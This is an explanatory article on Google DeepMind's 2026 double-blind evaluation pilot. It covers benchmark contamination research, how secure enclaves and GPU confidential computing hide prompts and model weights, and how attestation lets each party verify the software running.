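# How Google DeepMind's double-blind AI evaluation pilot works

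## The conflict between secret test questions and secret models

In August 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, announced a pilot in which outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's language models, without showing Google the test questions or seeing the model's inner workings. The model is proprietary, meaning that Google lets people use it but does not publish it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presented the method as the end of an old trade-off, in which either the tester had to give the company the questions or the company had to give the tester the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a joint technical report written by people from all five organisations that took part, gives a fuller account.

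### Weights, prompts and benchmarks

A language model produces text by calculation. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers, called weights, until the calculation produces useful continuations of the text it is given. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Running the model also takes inference code, the program that passes a user's text (the prompt) through the weights and turns the result into an answer. Companies with proprietary models keep both the weights and the code on their own servers because, according to Trask and colleagues, the weights embody a huge investment and valuable intellectual property, and may carry capabilities that could do harm in the wrong hands.

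Customers use such a model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet to the company's server, which runs the model and returns an answer. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the server has to decrypt it because the model works on readable text. The company therefore has a readable copy of every prompt at least until the calculation ends, and for longer if it keeps a log.

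That matters little to most customers but a good deal to someone running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. Some benchmarks have right answers, such as MATH, a collection of competition problems with 5,000 in its test set. Others measure conduct. The prompts in AILuminate, the benchmark used in the pilot's first test, are meant to draw out dangerous or hateful material, and graders judge whether the model has produced any. In both cases the score is meant to show how the model behaves on similar prompts outside the test, which it can do only if the test prompts are new to the model.

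### How much a leaked test distorts the score

Benchmark contamination occurs when test items reach a model or its developer before the test. Isaac and colleagues compare it to a student who has glimpsed the exam paper, so that a perfect mark is little evidence of what the student knows. It can happen by accident, since developers gather enormous amounts of training text from the web, including copies of public benchmarks. Someone can also reuse a log of API prompts in a later training set without knowing that it contains test items. A developer can also contaminate a benchmark deliberately, by training on the test items or on close imitations of them.

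In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training dozens of small models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million weights. They mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into each model's otherwise ordinary training text. With up to about 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, the scores rose sharply to the maximum.

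The models had memorized the problems without learning any mathematics. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of the clean models at every model size and every dose. Recall also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each next word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

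A finer measure picks up much smaller doses. Cross-entropy loss records how improbable the model finds the reference solution, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it to the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the amount of computation spent on training and R the number of copies of the test set. The term E(R) is the loss that would remain after unlimited computation. For clean text it came to 3.594. A single copy of the test set was enough to bring almost all the models below that figure, so that, if the curve really does extend to infinity, one copy bought more than any amount of further training on clean text could have. With 316 copies E(R) dropped to 0.0347.

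How far this carries over to a commercial model is uncertain. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the smallest model trained on some 680 million, so 100 copies equalled about a fifth of its training text. One stray copy would be a vastly smaller share of a large commercial model's training text, and in the study, adding fresh text also diluted the effect. However, larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies. Trask and colleagues cite the study for the claim that inflation grows with contamination and model size. That is right, but accuracy barely changed until the training text included many copies. This suggests the experiment is better evidence about deliberate or repeated training on a test than about a single accidental leak.

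The MATH experiment also covered only problems with right answers. A developer who trained on a safety benchmark's prompts would presumably teach the model to refuse those particular prompts, which might leave it just as willing to answer similar ones. This parallel is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### How often tests leak

Developers seldom publish their training text, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in the finished models. Xu, Wang and colleagues did this for 31 models, all now old, in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024). They used MATH and GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. Each has a training split, which developers may use to improve a model, and a test split, which they are supposed to leave alone.

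The method relies on a model predicting text it has trained on better than a paraphrase of that text. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each benchmark, then measured how well each model predicted the original and the paraphrases, for instance by checking whether it could supply the next five tokens from a random starting point. In their worked example, a model gets 38.47% of these sequences right on the original and 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44.06%. They computed this drop separately for the training and test splits, then subtracted the test split's drop from the training split's. A large positive difference suggests that the model trained on the training split but not the test split.

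About half of the 31 models showed signs of this. Trask and colleagues describe this as strong evidence of benchmark leakage for roughly half the models, which is easy to misread because the figure refers to training splits. Using those is acceptable if the developer discloses it, and Xu and colleagues wrote that their metric "does not imply cheating". They were more cautious about test questions, describing possible leaks in many models. Their most concrete example is Qwen-1.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It correctly completed every sampled five-token sequence in 223 examples from the GSM8K training split, 67 from the MATH training split and 25 from the MATH test split.

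The study may be more useful for showing how badly detection can fail, which means that an evaluator who has lost control of a test cannot count on finding out afterwards. If both splits leak equally, the difference between them is close to zero, just as it is for a clean model. Aquila2-34B, another Chinese model, was accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, yet it did poorly on the five-token check. Its training had evidently used a different layout, because the model predicted the words "The answer is" where the benchmark has a row of hash signs before the answer.

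### What a developer can do with an evaluator's prompts

The third study concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests. The paper discloses that many of its authors work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. It found that the organisers let a few companies test unreleased models privately without requiring them to publish every result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

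A company that may choose among results gains even when its variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true skill plus some luck, and the best of several draws is on average luckier than any one of them:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k] for N ≥ 2,

where β̂_k is the measured score of variant k. To check this in practice, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants that really did differ came out at 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

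Trask and colleagues write that one laboratory tested 27 variants, which is documented. Their further claim that it then published the top scorer goes beyond the evidence. Singh and colleagues established only that the rules allowed this, because they had no access to the private variants' final scores. Picking the best of many results is also a different fault from contamination. It requires no leaked question, so keeping the prompts secret would not by itself prevent it.

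Another part of the same paper is much more relevant to the pilot. A company that serves its model to the Arena through its own API can collect every prompt that visitors send to that model. To measure how much training on such prompts helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion weights, identical except for the share of Arena data in the final stage of training. Another model then judged how often each version beat Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the mix, and 49.9% at 70%. The gain did not extend to MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark unrelated to the Arena, where the same three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

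Part of the explanation is that people repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month. But according to the paper, a developer can also benefit without training on the prompts. It can use them to decide which other data to favour, or as patterns for generating synthetic examples. An evaluator who searched the training data for the original questions would not find them.

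The studies make a good case that leaked tests can distort scores and that the API is a real channel for leaks. None of them documents a company training on prompts that an outside evaluator had sent under a promise of confidentiality. The argument for the pilot is that companies have the opportunity to misuse such prompts and that misuse would be hard to detect.

### Earlier ways round the conflict

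Evaluators have long sent their prompts to the company under a contract that forbids any other use of them. The company may also agree to zero logging, which means setting its servers to keep no record of the prompts. Both Isaac and colleagues and Trask and colleagues say that such measures have long kept outside test prompts confidential, and neither gives an example of a failure. But the prompts still arrive in readable form on machines that the company controls, and the evaluator cannot check that every log was off and every copy deleted. A contract also cannot prevent an honest mistake and only settles who is to blame. Xu and colleagues had already urged caution in 2024 about submitting benchmark data to proprietary models through APIs, because the provider might train on it.

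The public can verify even less. Fortune (2026) reported that nobody requires the leading AI companies to run safety tests or to report them to a set standard, so everyone else has to trust what the companies say about the results. When an evaluator vouches for a score under a zero-logging agreement, people who rely on that score are still partly trusting the company.

The opposite solution is to give the evaluator the model. This is easy with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The evaluator downloads the file and runs the test on its own computers, and the developer never sees a prompt. With a proprietary model, the company would have to give an outsider the asset it guards most closely, and it could not control where that copy went next. Trask and colleagues note that some evaluators do get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes work, such as probing a model's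 internal activity, which ordinary APIs don't permit. Such access tends to go to people with close ties to the company, sometimes its own employees. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had ever received a frontier model's weights "in the clear" (unencrypted) to protect a benchmark. That claim doesn't cover weights shared for other reasons, and it is limited to what they happen to know, though between them they work for a leading developer and several testing bodies.

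A third approach publishes the questions and hides only the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed it for tests of dangerous knowledge, where a published answer key would amount to a manual. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Experts write questions and hash their answers, mixing the question into each hash so that an attacker cannot prepare one table of guesses for the whole test. An auditor, who never has to see the correct answers, sends the questions to the other experts, keeps those on which the hashed answers agree, and publishes the questions in plain text beside the hashes. Any developer can then put the questions to a model, hash its answers in the same way and check them against the published hashes.

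Bricman describes most of the scheme's limits. Changing one character of an answer changes the whole hash, so each question needs a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer must also be hard to guess, since an attacker can find a yes-or-no answer by hashing both options and seeing which one matches. A deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per hash on one processor core, slows guessing but doesn't prevent it. Because developers run the test themselves, they can misreport the score in either direction.

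Hashing hides the answers, but the pilot needs to keep the questions secret. With hashing, the questions are public from the first day, and a developer with competent staff can work out answers and train on them. A benchmark like AILuminate has no answer key to hash, because a model can refuse a dangerous request, or comply with it, in countless ways. Bricman considered disguising the questions as well, but whatever makes a question unreadable to the developer is liable to make it unusable for the model. The model has to run on readable questions somewhere, and each of these older arrangements exposes the questions, the model or both at that point.

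### What "double-blind" means in the pilot

To keep both the questions and the model secret, the pilot runs the test inside a secure enclave, a computer or virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even its operator should not be able to read it. The evaluator sends in the prompts, and Google sends in the weights. "Double-blind" here means only that Google cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the weights. The term comes from medicine, where it describes trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the treatment. Its use here is open to dispute, since both sides knew which model was being tested.

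Besides the weights and prompts, the model's answers and each side's code can also contain secrets. The answers can reveal the test questions, and the code may reveal methods that its owner would rather keep private. The table shows who may see what, and where the pilot departed from the design.

| | Google (model owner) | AVERI or Singapore AISI (evaluator) |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
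| The model's answers | No | Yes; AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them in the first test |
| Weights | Yes | No |
| Google's inference code | Yes | In the design, all except blacked-out passages, which may perform only harmless operations; in the pilot, some code escaped this check |
| The evaluator's code | In the design, all except blacked-out passages under the same restriction | Yes |
| Results | Only if the parties agree to it beforehand | Yes, under the same agreement |

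Five organisations took part, and their roles overlap somewhat:

- **Google**, through Google DeepMind, supplied the model, and its cloud business supplied the computer on which the tests ran.
- **AVERI**, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, carried out the first test and graded the answers. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes the institute, which he founded, as a US non-profit think tank working to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".
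- **MLCommons**, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, provided the prompts for that test from an unused part of AILuminate.
- **The Singapore AI Safety Institute** (Singapore AISI) ran the second test with its own private prompts, which aimed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.
- **OpenMined**, a non-profit founded in 2017, wrote PySyft, the open-source software through which the parties submitted, approved and ran their code. It had tried out the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, but with a public model and public questions, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* recounts.

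MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists AVERI, Google and Google DeepMind as collaborators in the MLCommons working group on AI risk, which also developed the hazard definitions and grading criteria for AILuminate. Trask and colleagues say that the data providers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms and that MLCommons did not share them "broadly" with the group's members, which leaves open whether some members saw them. Google also had another double role, which is harder to avoid. It owned the model being tested and operated the machine on which the evaluators' prompts had to stay hidden from it.

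## How a secure enclave hides data from the computer's operator

Whoever runs a computer can normally read its memory, including data that arrived encrypted. A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines (complete computers simulated in software) on each physical computer. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can ordinarily read the memory of every one. Google could therefore have read AVERI's prompts if the evaluation had run on an ordinary cloud machine.

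### Privacy and veracity

Trask and colleagues describe two ways an untrustworthy operator could cheat a customer. It could read the customer's data, which would breach privacy. It could also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results, which would breach what they call veracity. In an evaluation, the operator might breach veracity by answering the prompts with a better-behaved model than the one supposedly under test. It might also run the agreed software with an extra line that saves a copy of every prompt, which would breach the evaluator's privacy too.

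An enclave protects privacy by encrypting memory and blocking the hypervisor's access to it. It protects veracity through attestation, a signed statement of which software has loaded. Each party checks this statement before sending anything secret. According to Trask and colleagues, these guarantees can be broken, but only if the operator and the chip's manufacturer collude.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's technology by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), points out that enclaves do not prevent an operator from denying service, for example by shutting down the computer. Google could therefore have stopped a test it disliked, but stopping it would not have revealed the prompts.

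### From the factory secret to the disk

The manufacturer burns a different set of secret numbers into each chip's silicon. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer also publishes certificates confirming that each public key belongs to one of its chips. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from a genuine chip and not from software imitating one, as long as nobody has extracted the secrets or misused the manufacturer's certification keys.

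To encrypt the customer's data, the chip uses a memory-encryption key, separate from the signing key, that it generates each time an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. According to Gu and colleagues, the processor's memory controller encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts them on the way back. Anyone who copied the contents of the memory chips would get only ciphertext, the scrambled output of encryption. The data are readable inside the processor because its circuits do arithmetic on unencrypted numbers.

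Software inside the enclave separately encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. Once the enclave shuts down and those keys are gone, any files left on Google's disks should be unreadable.

### Intel TDX and the NVIDIA H100

The pilot's virtual machine combined an Intel processor with one NVIDIA H100, the type of graphics processing unit (GPU) that runs most large AI models. Google had only recently made this combination generally available to customers. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced H100 support in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's product for running an agreed program on several parties' secret data.

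Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) turns a virtual machine into an isolated "trust domain". Ubuntu's *Security* documentation lists its main parts, which include a security module that Intel supplies and signs, tables that protect the translation of memory addresses, and an encryption engine that can handle many keys. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it cannot read the machine's private memory, and the hardware detects attempts to alter that memory. One bit in each memory address marks whether that part of memory is private or shared. Network cards and other devices can reach only the shared part, so software in the enclave has to encrypt anything secret before putting it there.

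TDX alone would protect a language model, but the model would run slowly. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise on two small models of 3 and 4 billion weights. The sensitive steps stayed in a TDX virtual machine, while the heavy matrix multiplications went to an ordinary GPU after random noise was added to hide the numbers. This was almost twice as fast as running everything on the processor. Without the noise, an attacker who saw the intermediate numbers reaching the GPU could reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy, so hiding the text of a prompt is not enough if the operator can watch the calculation.

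The pilot avoided this problem by extending the enclave to the GPU. The H100 has its own identity key, fixed at manufacture, and runs only firmware (built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed. When the H100 starts in confidential mode, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall that blocks the host (the physical machine and the software Google runs on it). Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers from outside. The share that returned a value was 7.94% in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not made public the purpose of the 1,042 positions that were still readable in confidential mode, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them.

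The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, however. NVIDIA said in its 2023 introduction to the technology, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, that it left the memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor and is safe from everyday physical attack tools. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way of disguising weights in GPU memory, adds that a model reads its weights on every pass, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. It says GPU memory is unencrypted in both the H100's generation and the newer Blackwell chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe data in GPU memory as encrypted in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, but they studied speed and did not audit security.

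During the pilot, Gemini's weights and the evaluators' prompts were unencrypted in the GPU's memory, behind a firewall. The machine's Intel CPU does "encrypt data in RAM at the hardware level", as Trask and colleagues say secure enclaves do, but its NVIDIA GPU does not.

### Crossing between the two chips

TDX bars the GPU from the virtual machine's private memory, and the operator controls the wires between the CPU and the GPU, so every transfer needs its own encryption. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how this works. The NVIDIA driver, a program inside the virtual machine, first carries out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange with the GPU's firmware, which lets the two sides arrive at the same secret over a line that others can overhear. They then use that secret to derive separate keys for different channels and directions. Gu and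 colleagues list 44 of these keys for the H100.

To send data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a "bounce buffer", an area of shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it into its protected memory. Results come back the same way.

The cipher, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, also guards against tampering. The sender attaches a tag calculated from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and gets a different tag if anyone has changed the message. Both ends also keep a counter that is used to encrypt each message, so the same prompt sent twice produces different ciphertext, and a message that an attacker records and resends fails the check.

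Gu and colleagues examined this traffic on an H100, though with an AMD processor instead of an Intel one. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left much of the surrounding bookkeeping data readable. A malicious host might alter that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of some transfers also revealed something about their size. The leaks they list would not by themselves reveal the text of a prompt. The researchers could not judge the security of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that programs use to run calculations on the GPU, because important parts of it are closed-source.

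### One prompt's route to the GPU and back

Trask and colleagues' account of the first test, together with NVIDIA's description of confidential mode, gives the following route for a single prompt.

1. AVERI's computer checks the attestation and opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites. The connection ends inside the enclave, so Google's network and hypervisor carry only ciphertext.
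2. Software in the enclave decrypts the prompt, which is now readable inside the Intel processor. Whenever the processor writes it to private memory, TDX encrypts it again.
3. The evaluation software passes the prompt to Google's Model Server, the program that runs Gemini. It does so over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine.
4. The server turns the prompt into tokens. The NVIDIA driver encrypts these and places them in the bounce buffer, where the host can see ciphertext.
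5. The GPU decrypts the tokens into its own memory, which already holds the weights, and calculates on readable numbers.
6. The output returns to the processor through the bounce buffer, encrypted once more.
7. The enclave sends the finished answer back over the encrypted connection, and AVERI decrypts and grades it.

Google's own program receives the prompt in readable form at the third step. Encryption hides the prompt from Google as the machine's operator, but not from code Google wrote that needs to read it. The pilot therefore also needed a way to stop that code from sending anything out.

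### How much of the security is cryptographic

When Isaac and colleagues announced the pilot, they described "cryptographically secure environments" and a cryptographic "box" that confines the test. These descriptions are accurate for data on the network, on the disk, in the Intel processor's memory and in the bounce buffer. An attacker would have to break a well-studied cipher or obtain a key to read that data. Attestation also relies on cryptographic signatures.

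Describing the protection as cryptographic is not accurate for the calculation itself. While the model runs, the prompt and the weights are readable inside the processor and the GPU. Intel's isolation rules, NVIDIA's firewall and the difficulty of getting inside a chip keep the operator from reading them. A design fault or a skilled physical attack could expose the data without anyone breaking the encryption. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* contrasts "hardware-based isolation", meaning enclaves, with "cryptographic protocols". By that classification, the pilot uses hardware-based isolation, so "hardware-enforced", which Trask and colleagues also use, is the better description.

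### What purely cryptographic methods would require

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. An evaluator would encrypt its prompts and send them to Google, which would run the model on the ciphertext and return an answer that only the evaluator could decrypt. The weights would never leave Google's servers. The evaluator would have to trust the mathematics and the software implementing it to keep its prompts secret, but would not have to trust Intel, NVIDIA or Google to do so. It would still have to trust Google to use the right model, since the encryption does not show which weights produced an answer.

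Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private inputs while revealing only the result. In a common form, the parties split their numbers into random-looking shares and exchange messages during the calculation. Trask and colleagues illustrate the goal with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. In their solution, an enclave receives both balances, compares them and deletes them. They also call this enclave scheme "secure multi-party computation", so it is easy to confuse with the purely cryptographic version, in which no machine ever holds both balances in readable form. Participants in the cryptographic version have to trust that those holding shares will not pool them, and some protocols are secure only if everyone follows the rules.

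A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Google could address veracity by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and then using such a proof to show that a particular answer came from those weights. The evaluator would only have to trust the proof system and, for some systems, whoever set it up. But Google would have to run the model on the prompt to produce the proof, so this method alone would not keep the prompt secret.

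These cryptographic methods are extremely slow for a language model. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the reported overhead at "hundreds of seconds per token". This is only a rough guide, because they give one figure for all three techniques and don't specify the model's size. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take more than five and a half hours, and a thousand such answers, produced one after another, would take about 230 days. On an H100 in confidential mode, a 7-billion-weight model producing 25 tokens a second for each request finishes a 200-token answer in eight seconds.

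Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation have problems besides speed. Batan Arachchige and colleagues note that both require changes to the model, and that existing schemes assume somebody carries out part of the calculation on unprotected data. For an evaluation, the changes may be as much of a problem as the delay, because the score would apply only to the altered model until someone showed that it behaved like the original.

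### How much confidential mode slows a model down

Trask and colleagues write that their system operates with less than 5% computing overhead. They did not measure the overhead themselves, but cite NVIDIA's 2023 introduction to confidential mode. The text of that post explains why overhead should be small when a program does a lot of calculation on little input, but it doesn't report a test of a language model.

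Phala, which sells confidential computing, did report a figure of that size in its benchmark *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024). Later tests have given a much wider range. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped several models in and out of an H100's memory in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two open-weight models on the same type of Google Cloud machine as the pilot in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid, whose employer Confidential.ai works in this field, have published results for newer Blackwell GPUs, as has the manufacturer, NVIDIA, in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

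| Source | GPU | Change in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | H100 | Overhead below 5% for most typical queries |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, swapping models | Throughput about 31–41% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, the pilot's machine type | Throughput 15.0% and 17.5% lower; first token 21.8% and 27.8% slower to arrive |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Throughput about 1–3% lower when well configured; penalties of 30–40% with standard software |
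| NVIDIA | Blackwell Ultra | Throughput 1.0–7.5% lower |

Throughput is the amount of text or number of requests a system handles in a given time. In two rows, the published figures have been converted so that all the drops are relative to normal mode. Wang and colleagues reported 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided by the lower throughput in confidential mode, and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues reported that normal mode was 45–70% faster.

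Most of the variation seems to come from how often data and commands move between the processor and the GPU, since the GPU calculates at full speed in either mode. In 2023 NVIDIA measured encrypted transfers to the H100 at roughly 4 gigabytes a second, so filling its 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 20 seconds. A benchmark run incurs that delay once, while a server that keeps swapping models incurs it repeatedly.

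Asad and Grunseid found a less obvious slowdown. Each command telling the GPU to start a piece of work took 15.7 microseconds to submit in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 in normal mode. A simulated step of text generation, which involves about 181 such commands, took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When they recorded the commands in advance and submitted them as a single package, the step took only 1.04 times as long. That result is from a B200, but an independent study they cite found the same pattern on the H100.

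For the pilot, Wang and colleagues' figures are probably a better guide than 5%, because they come from the same hardware. But Google's Model Server may issue its commands quite differently from the software in that test, and nobody has published a measurement for Gemini. A delay of this size is acceptable for a benchmark anyway. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than the computing did.

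A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, so data has to pass between them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the H100's eight-GPU confidential mode leaves this data unencrypted. Blackwell chips encrypt it, and Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 3% when they split a model of 229 billion weights across eight of them.

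## How each party checks what is running in the enclave

The software inside an enclave can read the prompts, so AVERI needed to know exactly what the machine was running before sending them. Google needed to know the same before sending the weights.

### The trusted computing base

That software includes much more than the evaluation program. Trask and colleagues list the firmware that starts the virtual machine, the kernel at the core of its operating system, the init system that starts other services, the container runtime and the application image. (A container packages a program with the libraries it needs.) These layers make up the trusted computing base, and a serious flaw in any one of them could expose the prompts or the weights.

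Some features that are normal on other computers count as flaws in the enclave. Administrators usually manage a server through SSH, a remote login service, but here SSH would let an administrator change the code after the other party had checked it. The enclave's operating system must therefore disable remote login, keyboard, mouse and screen, and its applications must have little or no ability to send messages out.

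The processor's microcode and security firmware run beneath all this and are closed-source, so the participants have to trust Intel for them. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since Intel also vouches for the signature on the attestation report. They note that the signing key depends on the firmware's version, so a machine cannot pass off an old version as a new one, and a checker can reject any version that is too old. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot use it to target AVERI.

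### Measuring each layer as it loads

Measuring a piece of software means computing its cryptographic hash. Each layer measures the next one before handing over control. On a machine like the pilot's, Intel's TDX module measures the firmware, and the chain continues up to the container.

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains where the hashes go. The TDX module writes the firmware's hash to a register that nothing can change for the rest of the enclave's life. Later layers share a few "run-time" registers, which software can extend but not overwrite. Each extension follows the formula

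MR_new = hash(MR_old ∥ hash(measured data)),

where MR is the register's value and ∥ means joining two strings end to end.

Suppose an attacker has altered the kernel so that it leaks prompts, but the bootloader, the small program that loads the kernel, is still genuine. The bootloader hashes the altered kernel and extends the register with the result before the kernel starts. The kernel could then record a false measurement for the container, but it could not remove its own from the register. To restore the expected value, it would have to find an input that hashes to the right result, which nobody can feasibly do. If the attacker also altered the bootloader, the mismatch would appear in the bootloader's measurement, which the firmware takes.

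Even a small difference in what is measured changes a register's final value. Google Cloud's sample code calculates this value for virtual machines that differ only in the number identifying their security technology. For one register, it begins a0b5ff for AMD's SEV and 0cca9e for Intel's TDX. But every legitimate update also changes the value, as does a change in loading order, so the machine keeps an event log of everything it has measured. A checker can repeat the calculation from the log, confirm that the results match the registers, and then look up the entries it cares about.

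### Tying a hash to source code

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running the same software as before, or the same software that someone else has, but not what that software does. People learn that by reading the source code, which a compiler turns into the files the machine loads.

Reproducible builds connect the source code to the enclave's measurement. If the build process is fully deterministic, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. AVERI could read the source, compile it and compare the result with the enclave's measurement, or ask someone it trusts to do so. Trask and colleagues note that one person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

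Most builds are not reproducible without some effort. A 2024 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, listed the usual causes as timestamps, randomness, undeclared inputs and differences in the compiler and its tools. A build that writes the current time into a file gives a new hash every time it runs. The remedies include specifying the exact version of every package and building inside a sandbox that restricts what the process can do. The talk's examples of reproducible builds included virtual machine firmware from Amazon's cloud business.

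### Checking the report

The enclave sends its register values in a signed attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. A party that receives a quote must check that the signature is genuine, the report is new and the measurements match the expected values.

Intel certifies a key for each chip, called the provisioning certification key. A protected program in the processor creates a separate attestation key, has it signed with the provisioning key, and then signs the report with the attestation key. The checker follows the signatures from the report to the attestation key, then to the provisioning key and finally to Intel. It should also make sure that Intel has not revoked the provisioning key's certificate. The H100 issues a separate report on its own firmware, and the pilot's software included NVIDIA's attestation kit.

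A report can have a genuine signature and still be out of date. An operator could save a report from a machine running the approved software, restart the machine with different software and send the saved copy. To prevent this, the checker sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the enclave includes in the report before signing. A report saved earlier cannot contain this number because the checker had not yet chosen it.

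The operator might still run the approved software in a real enclave, obtain a fresh report with the right nonce, and pass it on from another machine that is waiting for the prompts. To prevent this, the enclave in Trask and colleagues' design creates a temporary pair of keys when it starts. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in the signed report. The checker uses that public key to set up its encrypted connection, so only the software described in the report can decrypt what the checker sends.

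### An accepted program and a refused one

Google's tutorial *Use Confidential Space with protected resources* shows the whole exchange with two invented companies. UWear makes a wearable device and holds its customers' sleep data, and USleep has a program that rates people's sleep. UWear reads the program's code and writes the hash of its container into a policy.

USleep then starts the program, which opens an encrypted connection to UWear and requests a token from Google's attestation service. The token is a signed statement of what the service found when it checked the machine. Its nonce is a hash of secret material from the encrypted connection. Only the two ends of the connection can calculate this hash, so an old or relayed token would have the wrong nonce.

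UWear's software compares the token with its policy and releases the data only if every check succeeds. For the second run, the tutorial changes the one line of USleep's code that names the company the token is meant for, then rebuilds the container.

| UWear's check | Approved program | Altered program |
|---|---|---|
| The container's hash matches the one in the policy | Pass | Fail |
| The token is meant for UWear | Pass | Fail |
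| The nonce matches this connection | Pass | Pass |
| Google's attestation service issued the token | Pass | Pass |
| The hardware is of an allowed type | Pass | Pass |
| Secure boot, which blocks unsigned startup software, is on | Pass | Pass |
| The system software is Confidential Space | Pass | Pass |
| Outcome | UWear sends the data | UWear sends nothing |

Either failure alone would have led to a refusal. Editing any other line of the program would also have changed the hash.

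The accepted run also shows that attestation can confirm that UWear's approved program is running, but not that its output is correct. UWear sends a record for a user called Amy, with 270 minutes of light sleep, 135 of deep sleep and 105 of REM sleep, which add up to eight and a half hours. The program apparently miscalculates the total and replies that it is less than 8 hours. The tutorial gives this as the correct output.

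### How Confidential Space divides the work

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes three roles. The workload author writes the program and packages it as a container. The workload operator runs it and has full administrative control of the cloud project, but cannot see the data or change the program. The data collaborators own the secret inputs and decide which program may use them.

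An organisation can hold several roles. In the pilot, Google and the evaluators were the data collaborators, and Google was also an author because its libraries ran Gemini. The other software on the machine came from OpenMined and NVIDIA. In Trask and colleagues' design, either party may launch the enclave, and the only special power this gives it is to switch the machine off.

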